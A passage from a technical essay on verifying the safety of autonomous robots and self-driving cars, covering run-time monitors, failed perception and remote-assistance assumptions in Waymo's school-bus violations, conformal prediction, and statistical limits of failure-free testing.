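A more practical design guarantees that the car can stop. It then tries to clear the lane, using remote staff or a tow truck if necessary, but does not guarantee success. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants companies to demonstrate this before they deploy cars at scale. His proposed tests include clearing disabled vehicles quickly, rerouting during emergencies and coping with surges in traffic. Waymo says it will work with the city on the lessons.

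Stopping a robot arm can also be unsafe, because an arm that stops while pressing on a hand keeps the hand trapped. SARA shield's proof covers the force of the initial impact but not the pressure that follows. In the tests, a separate force sensor triggered a response within 100 ms. A designer who relies on this response has to verify it too.

### What remains to be verified

A run-time monitor saves engineers the most work by removing the need to verify the policy. They can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety proof, provided that the monitor and the machine stay the same. *SanDRA* (2025) even lets a large language model make a car's driving decisions, with reachability checks and emergency plans running alongside it. The monitor also has less to check than a network verifier, because it checks one plan from the machine's current state, while the verifier must cover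 every state in a region.

Engineers can even leave the software that searches for emergency plans unverified, because a faulty plan is dangerous only if a separate verifier accepts it. Finding a plan may require complicated optimisation, but checking one mainly requires comparing it with the places other road users could occupy. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each planning component has to supply an emergency trajectory along with its intended one, and the verifier makes this comparison. If the search fails, the car becomes more cautious, as it did in 14 of the BMW cases.

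The verifier also needs a proof that covers its rounding errors and longest running time. The switch between the policy and the backup needs a proof too, and the policy must be able to send commands to the motors only through this switch. Written proofs also need checking, since they can contain mistakes. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, correct one in the theory of one of their own earlier controllers.

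The backup has to work on the actual machine, even with worn brakes and a full load. Engineers have to test it regularly, because it may go unused for months and a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. They also have to justify every limit in the model, such as how fast a person can move, and show that the final state is safe in the place where the machine will stop.

The monitor also depends on sensors to locate the objects around it. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor can approve a plan that passes through where the pedestrian is standing.

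## Checking the assumptions about perception, people and the physical system

A monitor that approves a path through an undetected pedestrian can be working exactly as its designers proved it would, because their proof assumed that the sensors would find the pedestrian. Let $A$ be the event that every assumption behind a proof holds. If the proof gives zero risk whenever $A$ holds, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \underbrace{P(\text{harm and } A)}_{=\,0} + P(\text{harm and not } A) \le P(\text{not } A).$$

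The real machine's risk is therefore at most the probability that some assumption fails. The proof establishes safety with probability one for that machine only if all the assumptions hold with probability one.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars encounters 5,000 stopped school buses a week. The planner is correct and never passes a bus when the perception software reports flashing red lights, but that software wrongly reports the lights as off in 1 encounter in 10,000. If the car drives on each time, the fleet illegally passes a bus once every two weeks on average. These figures are invented, but Waymo's record with school buses shows how such failures happen and that perception is only one of the causes.

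### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

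In Austin, Texas, cameras on the school district's buses recorded more cases. By November 20 the district had documented 19, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo had installed a software fix across its fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 1, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). The district counted this as the 20th citation.

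On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, a formal step because every affected car already had the new software. The same month, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official said in a trade-press article on file with the Oregon Legislature that "another two or three violations" followed.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January violations in detail. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped as it approached a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop,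 four of them before the Waymo moved, and there were no crashes.

Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Another Austin case, on March 25, also came under federal investigation.

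In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times, the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The agency's finding shows that the violations continued after the fix, but not that they became more frequent. The faulty software was in use for about three months, and the period after the fix is much longer, so comparing the rates requires the number of encounters in each period. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but the answer is not public.

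Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week. If that means 5,000, they had about 100,000 encounters over roughly 20 school weeks, and the 33 violations in Austin and Atlanta by January come to roughly one in 3,000 encounters. This estimate is very rough, since the encounters are nationwide and the violations come from two districts, but it suggests that the invented rate of 1 in 10,000 was not pessimistic.

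In January the company also said it was confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and the five other vehicles on January 12 are consistent with that claim. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that such replies distract from an avoidable danger that had recurred dozens of times despite at least two attempted fixes. Even if Waymo is right about human drivers, the comparison does not show that the assumptions behind its own software hold. A fleet also repeats its mistakes in a way that separate human drivers don't, because every car runs the same software until the company changes it.

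### Which assumption failed

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the autumn violations to a software release of August 2025, not to a misread signal. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the release, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The fix made staying stopped for the bus take priority over clearing the road.

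In this case, the premise of a correct planner did not hold. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind with the older predictions, but it became dangerous when another part of the software changed. A proof about the planner that took the predictions as given would have missed the problem unless it covered every prediction the new release could make.

This cause does not explain all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the last on November 14, while Austin alone counted 20 by December 1. So at least eight had a different cause or one Waymo had not yet traced. If any of Atlanta's nine cases happened between May and the August release, the release cannot explain those either.

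Waymo's statement about the September 22 incident in Atlanta suggests a failure of the assumption that a car near a stopped bus can see the bus's signals. The recall report gives the same date for the first event it attributes to the software change, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The report doesn't identify that event as the Atlanta incident, so it is unclear whether the two explanations concern the same car.

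The assumption that a remote assistant would answer correctly failed on January 12. The November fix could not have helped if the car treated the answer as permission to go. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In its preliminary account, it does not say why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or whether the car's own sensors still showed the stop arms extended.

No cause has been made public for most of the other violations after the fix. One stated aim of the recall query is to find the causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

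### Listing the assumptions

An engineer can go through each step between the world and the motors and write down what has to be true there. For a car that must stop for school buses, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus | Low sun, an unfamiliar model of bus |
| The lights or stop arm are visible | The car approaches from the side |
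| No other rule overrides stopping | A rule about clearing the way for buses |
| A remote assistant answers correctly | A wrong "No" |
| The answer arrives in time | Many cars ask at once |
| The brakes work as modelled | Wear, ice |

If assumption $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the $p_i$, whether or not the failures are independent. Ten assumptions that each fail in at most one encounter in a million therefore give a total risk of at most ten in a million. To keep the total at one in a million, the designer would have to hold each to one in ten million.

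The sum covers only the assumptions on the list. Engineers can look for missing ones by studying past incidents or by asking people outside the design team to attack the system. They cannot measure the probability that an assumption is still missing, so they can only state how confident they are that the list is complete.

Listing the assumptions helps only if engineers then check them. NHTSA's letter of December 3, 2025 asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus. Less than six weeks later, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer in Austin. Engineers must also review the list after each software update, since the August release affected a rule that had seemed settled.

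An assumption can fail without causing a collision, so the inequality may overstate the risk. Waymo reported no collisions from the autumn violations, and pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the school buses. Avoiding pedestrians is a second layer of protection, but a designer can count it only to the extent that it does not rely on the same assumptions as stopping for buses. For example, a camera blinded by low sun could miss both the stop arm and a child.

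### Monitoring assumptions in operation

A machine can check some assumptions as it works. If a proof assumes that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s and the sensors measure one at 3 m/s, the machine can detect at once that its guarantee no longer holds, and slow down or stop. It can detect other failures only afterwards. If a person first appears in the sensor data 4 m away in an empty hall, the sensors must have missed them earlier. Some failures leave no sign, as when the sensors never detect a person who is nearby.

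A monitor reduces the risk by the share of failures it catches in time. If it catches 99% of the misread school buses in the first example, the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in a million, and the fleet illegally passes a bus about once every four years instead of once every two weeks. But the 99% must hold for the cases the perception software gets wrong, which are likely to be the hard ones. A monitor that uses the same blurred image may miss most of them.

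Having the car ask a human assistant when it is unsure adds an assumption about the assistant. Suppose the car asks about 1 stopped bus in 100, and the assistant wrongly clears it to go 1 time in 100. The fleet then makes one violation in 10,000 encounters, the same rate as from misread lights in the first example. A second assistant would cut this to one in a million if the two made mistakes independently, but a poor camera view would mislead both. Since waiting behind a school bus does little harm, a designer could instead have the car stay put until its own sensors show the bus's stop arm folded away, whatever the assistant answers.

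People can also answer too late. Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing a junction with dead traffic lights, and wait for the reply. During San Francisco's power cut on December 20, 2025, requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and replies slowed, according to a document on the website of the CPUC, the state regulator that licenses robotaxi services. Measuring response times on an ordinary day would not have revealed this delay, because it arose when hundreds of cars needed confirmation at the same moment.

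Regular tests of the physical system can replace continuous monitoring. The courier robot could brake from 1 m/s at the start of each eight-hour shift and check that it stops within 25 cm. Suppose its brakes fail without warning once in 10,000 working hours on average. A fault then goes unnoticed for about four hours on average, so the brakes are faulty about 0.04% of the time. An hourly test would lower this to 0.005%. More frequent tests would lower it further, but never to zero, because the brakes can fail between tests.

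Fleet data can reveal a failed assumption before anyone is hurt, because violations are much more common than injuries. Waymo found what it calls the first event through its own field monitoring, noticed in October that its cars were passing school buses more often, and finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first event. This monitoring shortens the time a fault stays on the road, but it can't prevent the first failures, because the company learns of the fault from them.

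### Bounding perception error

If a sensor's position error never exceeds $e$, the monitor can treat every obstacle as larger by $e$ on each side, and the safety proof still holds. At 1 m/s, the courier robot needs 1.55 m to stop before a person reaches it. If its sensor can overestimate distances by up to 12 cm, the robot must start braking by the time the measured distance falls to 1.67 m.

It is hard to justify the assumption that the measurement error never exceeds the allowance. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the robot measures the distance ten times a second. With an allowance of 6 cm, the person is nearer than the monitor assumes in about 1 reading in 740, or every 74 seconds. With 12 cm, this happens about once in three years of continuous use. The second figure holds only if the bell curve is accurate six standard deviations from the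 mean. A glass door or a mirror can produce an error of several metres, which would be practically impossible under the bell curve.

Enlarging detected objects does not help if the sensors miss an object completely. Nor does it help if the software misclassifies what it detects, such as reading an extended stop arm as folded. The monitor can choose the cautious interpretation only when the software is uncertain, so somebody has to measure how often the software is confident but wrong.

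Repeated measurements reduce risk less when their errors share a cause. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is one in ten billion. But if the camera misses a person because of a dark coat against a dark wall, it is likely to miss them in the next four frames too, so the probability of five misses in a row is closer to 1%. Combining a camera with a radar has the same weakness. If each independently misses 1 object in 1,000, both miss the same object one time in a million. If heavy rain also blinds both to 1 object in 10,000, the rate of joint misses is about a hundred times higher.

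### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound with a stated probability, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. To bound the error in predicting where a pedestrian will be in one second, an engineer would:

1. Collect $n$ cases that the prediction software did not train on.
2. Measure the error in each case, as the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
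3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the errors, and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $q$.
4. In operation, treat the pedestrian as being anywhere within $q$ of the predicted position.

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 1%, $k$ is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.4 m, the car stays at least 0.4 m from each predicted position.

The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

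The same formula shows why the method can't give probability one. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes $k$ equal to $n+1$, but there are only $n$ errors to choose from, so the only valid radius is infinite. Even using the largest recorded error as the radius leaves a possible miss rate of $1/(n+1)$. Guaranteeing at most one miss in a billion would need at least 999,999,999 cases.

A miss rate of 1% per prediction is also far too high for a car that makes ten predictions a second, because it allows a miss every ten seconds on average. The engineer can instead apply the method to the largest error in each trip. The bound then covers every prediction in 99% of trips, but it is wider, and each trip counts as only one case.

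The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the circle often misses people in one group. Suppose 2% of pedestrians are children, who change direction more suddenly. If the circle contains 99.5% of adults but only 74.5% of children, the overall figure is still 99%. Calibrating separately for children fixes this, but a 1% miss rate requires recordings of at least 99 children, and software that can tell children from adults. Nobody can calibrate separately for every group that might matter.

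The 1% limit also applies only to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of calibration data, and the engineer has just one set. With 999 independent cases, the true miss rate for a particular set lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% with 95% probability. An engineer who wants high confidence that the actual machine meets the 1% limit must choose a larger radius or collect more data.

The most serious limitation is that the future must resemble the data. A new city, a snowfall or a software update can break exchangeability, and so can pedestrians' reactions to how the car drives. For example, errors recorded before Waymo's August 2025 release would have given no valid bound for the predictions after it. Some versions of the method widen the circle after each miss. They can hold the long-run miss rate near a target even when conditions change, but they respond only after a miss, and any miss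 could result in a collision.

### From the simulator to the machine

Engineers usually design a controller on a simple model, test it in a detailed simulator and then run it on the machine, so errors can enter at both steps. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the gap at the first step. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state that the model predicts from state $x$ under command $u$, and let $g(x,u)$ be the simulator's next state, averaged over its random noise. For each part $i$ of the state, such as position or heading, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ with

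$$|g_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u).$$

The gap can vary with the state and command, so the controller needs to be cautious only where the model is poor. The team samples states densely enough that every state is near a sample. From each sample, they run the simulator 1,000 times under every command and compare the average result with the model. They fit $\gamma_i$ to the differences and add margins for the limited number of runs and for the states between samples. The controller treats $\gamma_i$ as the maximum size of a disturbance, much like the 0.1 m limit for the corridor robot.

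They tested this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. Their earlier method, which did not account for the simulator's randomness, led to 44 collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting position, while the new controller led to none in the same number of runs from there. The paper gives the new controller a guarantee of 95.95%.

That guarantee holds with probability below one because a finite number of runs can only estimate an average. The team limits the error with Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance is at most $M$, the average of $N$ runs is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2 N)$. More runs lower this bound but never make it zero.

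The 95.95% figure is also inconsistent with the variance bounds printed in the paper. With those bounds, the formula gives a guarantee of about 57%, so either the bounds or the figure must be wrong. The proof also limits the chance of error for each state and command separately, but the bound must hold at hundreds of states in a row for a robot that updates its command 100 times a second. The zero collisions in the test are encouraging, but they do not correct the proof.

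Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the expected trajectory, the average over many runs. This average can be safe even when the individual runs are not. Suppose that in the corridor with 0.3 m of clearance on each side, half the runs drift 0.4 m to the left and half drift 0.4 m to the right. Every run hits a wall, even though the average path goes straight down the middle.

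For the second step, from the simulator to the real machine, the paper assumes that the simulator is close to reality and leaves measurements on real robots to future work. Those measurements would be slower, because engineers can place a simulated robot in any state instantly but have to drive a real one there.

For the corridor robot, an engineer could send the same steering commands to the simulator and the robot, and record how far apart their positions are after each one-second step. If the largest difference is 3 cm, adding it to the assumed disturbance of 10 cm gives a limit of 13 cm. The robot then stays within 26 cm of the centre line, which still fits the clearance. But by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, after 99 separate trials the difference in the next one can exceed the largest so far with a probability of up to 1%. This bound holds only while the floor,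 the load and the tyres stay as they were during the measurements.

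## Testing: what failure-free miles and trials can show

Running the complete machine tests its assumptions along with its software. On a real street, the planner, sensors and brakes have to work together, so a test can expose a problem that nobody anticipated. But a test without failures can only show that the probability of failure is below some limit greater than zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then completes $n$ trials without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes a clean record unlikely, so an engineer can reject every value that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

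$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the courier robot makes 3,000 deliveries without a fall, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it falls on at most 1 delivery in 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. More fall-free deliveries lower the limit but never bring it to zero. Similarly, no learning algorithm can confirm from data alone that a machine will stay safe forever.

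The 95% means that if the true probability of failure were above $3/n$, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Saying that the probability is below $3/n$ with 95% certainty is a different claim, which would require an assumption, made before the test, about how likely the machine was to fail.

In aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per hour. Supporting that rate by testing alone takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need 250 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 20,000 would need 50.

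The target for cars is easier. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is 275 million. If one death occurs, the car would need about 435 million miles by the same kind of calculation.

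### Starting with a prior belief

An engineer who has verified a car's emergency braking knows something about the car's safety before it drives a mile. Bayesian inference can express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the details they assumed without evidence.

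Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. In their main example, the assessor believes two things:

- With probability $\theta$, the car meets its engineering goal $\epsilon$, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
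- The rate can't be below $10^{-15}$ per mile, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The claim to support is that the car's death rate is at most the human rate, $p$. If nobody has died in $n$ miles, the least favourable prior puts all the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the human rate. The odds that the claim is true are then

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

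A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million. Starting from even odds takes 273 million, almost the same as the classical test, so the saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence.

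The formula for one death, with the same beliefs, gives much larger numbers:

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% prior confidence | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

A single death removes most of the advantage of a strong prior. The assessor's beliefs allow a good car to have a rate as low as $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile, and after a death the least favourable prior puts all the confidence in a good car at that rate. A death in any given mile is about 11 million times likelier at the human rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. The closer the believed risk is to zero, the more one failure counts against that belief, and a single failure rules out a risk of exactly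 zero.

Zhao and colleagues also consider how many miles it would take to show that a fleet with 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Their method requires 79 billion miles, while the classical and ordinary Bayesian methods require 5.0 to 6.4 billion. They describe the difference as 10 to 20 times, and argue that the extra miles are needed to avoid optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior.

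The amount of testing required is more manageable for machines with modest targets. Suppose a robot's engineers are 90% confident that it fails on at most 1 task in 10,000, and want to show that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The same formula requires about 830 tasks without failure, compared with 3,000 for the classical test.

### Could a proof supply the prior?

A formal proof can supply part of the prior, but the prior has to be about deaths per mile in the real car. The goal in the example is one death in about 9 billion miles. A proof that the braking monitor works in its model doesn't by itself justify 90% confidence in that rate. The assessor also has to believe that missed pedestrians, worn brakes, wrong answers from remote staff and any other failed assumptions will together cause deaths less often than that.

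Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on history, by asking what fraction of similar systems with similar proofs turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. By the rule of three, an assessor needs 29 comparable systems, all without a fault, to support a fraction of at least 90%. Makers of conventional protection systems might be able to assemble such a list, but 29 comparable self-driving cars would be hard to find.

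Even with a well-founded prior, no amount of failure-free driving in this method can support a failure rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. An engineer who wants to claim a rate of $10^{-12}$ must justify some confidence in that rate before the test.

### Deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumes no deaths, and two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars during those miles.

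Both Waymo cars were empty when human drivers hit them from behind, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. One was stopped in traffic in San Francisco, and humanoidliability.pages.dev's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates that crash to January 19, 2025. The other was slowing to turn into a car park in Arizona in September 2025 when a motorcyclist ran into it. The motorcyclist fell into the road, and an oncoming car struck him and drove off, according to the federal report described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

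A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, is outside both the period and the cities. A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes.

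A fair comparison has to include these deaths, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper limit of 2.3.

Waymo's figures count cars involved in crashes, mostly on city streets, so they are not directly comparable with the national figure of 1.09, which counts deaths on all roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a closer match. It counts 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's urban areas, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about six fatal crashes. A driver no safer than the human average would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence favours Waymo but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.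 The match is still rough, since the human data end in 2024 and don't cover Atlanta. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### Injuries and less serious crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated more precisely from the same mileage. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but if the long-run average were nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%, three or fewer crashes would occur only about 2% of the time. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

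Waymo's methods come from a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), in which the company compared its crash rates over its first 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. The study separated crashes by type and gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

Waymo has to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, they found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). They relied on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to publish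 it and Waymo's competitors mostly don't.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The measured reduction in injury crashes also depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS rate of 1.27. Waymo's rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes and focuses on the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The reduction is large with either benchmark, at 90% on Waymo's figures and 76% on those of IIHS.

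Some of Waymo's advantage comes from cars driving empty. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, so there were fewer people to injure. But reductions in airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, are about as large as those in injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference. The comparisons also leave out freeways, and none of the five cities has much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The journalist Zipper (2026) considers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, still unanswered.

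For the crashes these studies cover, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than average human drivers. Refuting a claim that the cars pose zero risk to pedestrians doesn't take statistics, because one of them struck a child in Santa Monica.

### New software and new cities

The rule of three applies only if every trial tests the same machine under the same conditions. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far but is weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Its total in four cities rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 262.7 million at the end of June 2026, or about 15 million miles a month. A release that stays in use for two months without a death would cover about 31 million miles. Those miles alone would support an upper limit of about 10 deaths per 100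 million miles, nine times the national human rate.

Miles from older releases are useful evidence about a new release only if the new one is no worse. Engineers usually intend this, but the August 2025 release made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a company redesigns a car after a serious crash, the earlier data may no longer apply.

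In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much retesting an update needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the human rate from a 90% prior. The extra miles depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
|---|---|
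| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last row is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start. The figure is higher because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, whereas for the new version the assessor has only the comparison with the old one. Driving the old version further does not reduce the 20% doubt about the change. If the assessor can justify the original 90% for the new version directly, it is better to start again.

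The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, where the assessor has to judge whether the roads, weather and other drivers are no more dangerous than in the old one. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has not yet operated.

### Trials that fail together

Cars in a fleet share software, so their miles are not independent. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Every car had the same weakness, which millions of miles on streets without roadworks could not have revealed.

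Shared conditions reduce the number of trials in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 cars operate in a city for 300 days and no citywide event strands the fleet. If each of the 300,000 car-days counted as a separate trial, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 100,000. But a power cut affects all the cars at once, so for this kind of failure there are only 300 trials, one per day. The limit is therefore 1 day in 100, which still allows three or four such days a year.

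Repeated tests have the same problem. If an engineer runs 3,000 tests in only 100 different situations, and the machine behaves identically each time a situation repeats, the tests amount to 100 trials. The limit is then 3%, not 0.1%. Before using the rule of three, a reviewer should therefore identify what could make many trials succeed or fail together, and count how many times it varied.

### Choosing the scenarios

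Most miles are uneventful, so many companies use scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose difficult situations and run them in a simulator or on a test track. For example, they might have a cyclist cross behind a turning bus and vary the speeds and distances in each run. This can find faults much faster than ordinary driving, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that it doesn't always.

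Suppose engineers divide all driving into 100 types of scenario and can run 10,000 tests. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of scenarios of one type. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 of the scenarios on the road, 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from ordinary driving have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. With 100 tests of each type, the chance is 63%. If the faulty type instead makes up a fifth of the scenarios on the road, about 2,000 of the random tests will be of that type, and they are almost certain to reveal the fault. The chance with 100 tests of each type is still 63%.

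Finding more faults also doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of those could reduce the risk less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

To turn scenario results into a risk, engineers need to know how often each type occurs. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of driving and the car fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of such scenarios, the overall probability of failure per scenario is

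$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Covering every type at least once doesn't determine any $\theta_i$, and the shares change with roadworks, seasons and new roads. Coverage also depends partly on how engineers divide the types, for instance whether they group speeds into bands of 5 or 20 mph. They therefore can't use coverage to tell when testing has reached an acceptable risk.

If all the tests succeed, concentrating them on rare scenarios weakens the limit on the overall risk. With $t_i$ tests of type $i$, the 95% limit on $\theta$ is about three times the largest value of $w_i/t_i$. In the example, the type that makes up a fifth of driving gets only 100 tests, so the limit is $3 \times 0.2/100$, or 0.6%. Spreading the same 10,000 tests in proportion to ordinary driving gives 0.03%, as in the rule of three. Targeted tests are still better for finding rare faults, but they are weaker evidence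 that few faults remain.

These limits apply to the real car only if the simulator is accurate, and a simulator that passes a comparison with the road may still be off by a wide margin. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a simulator passes if its rate of near misses is within 2 percentage points of the rate on the road. A further 50,000 simulated runs then measure the simulator's own rate to within 0.15 points, but that rate can still differ from the road's by up to 2 points.

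### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling lets engineers estimate the probability of failure on the road from tests that concentrate on dangerous conditions. They make those conditions more common in the simulator than on the road and give each failure in them less weight to compensate. If a scenario $x$ has probability $w(x)$ on the road and $g(x)$ in the simulator, a failure in that scenario counts as $w(x)/g(x)$ instead of 1.

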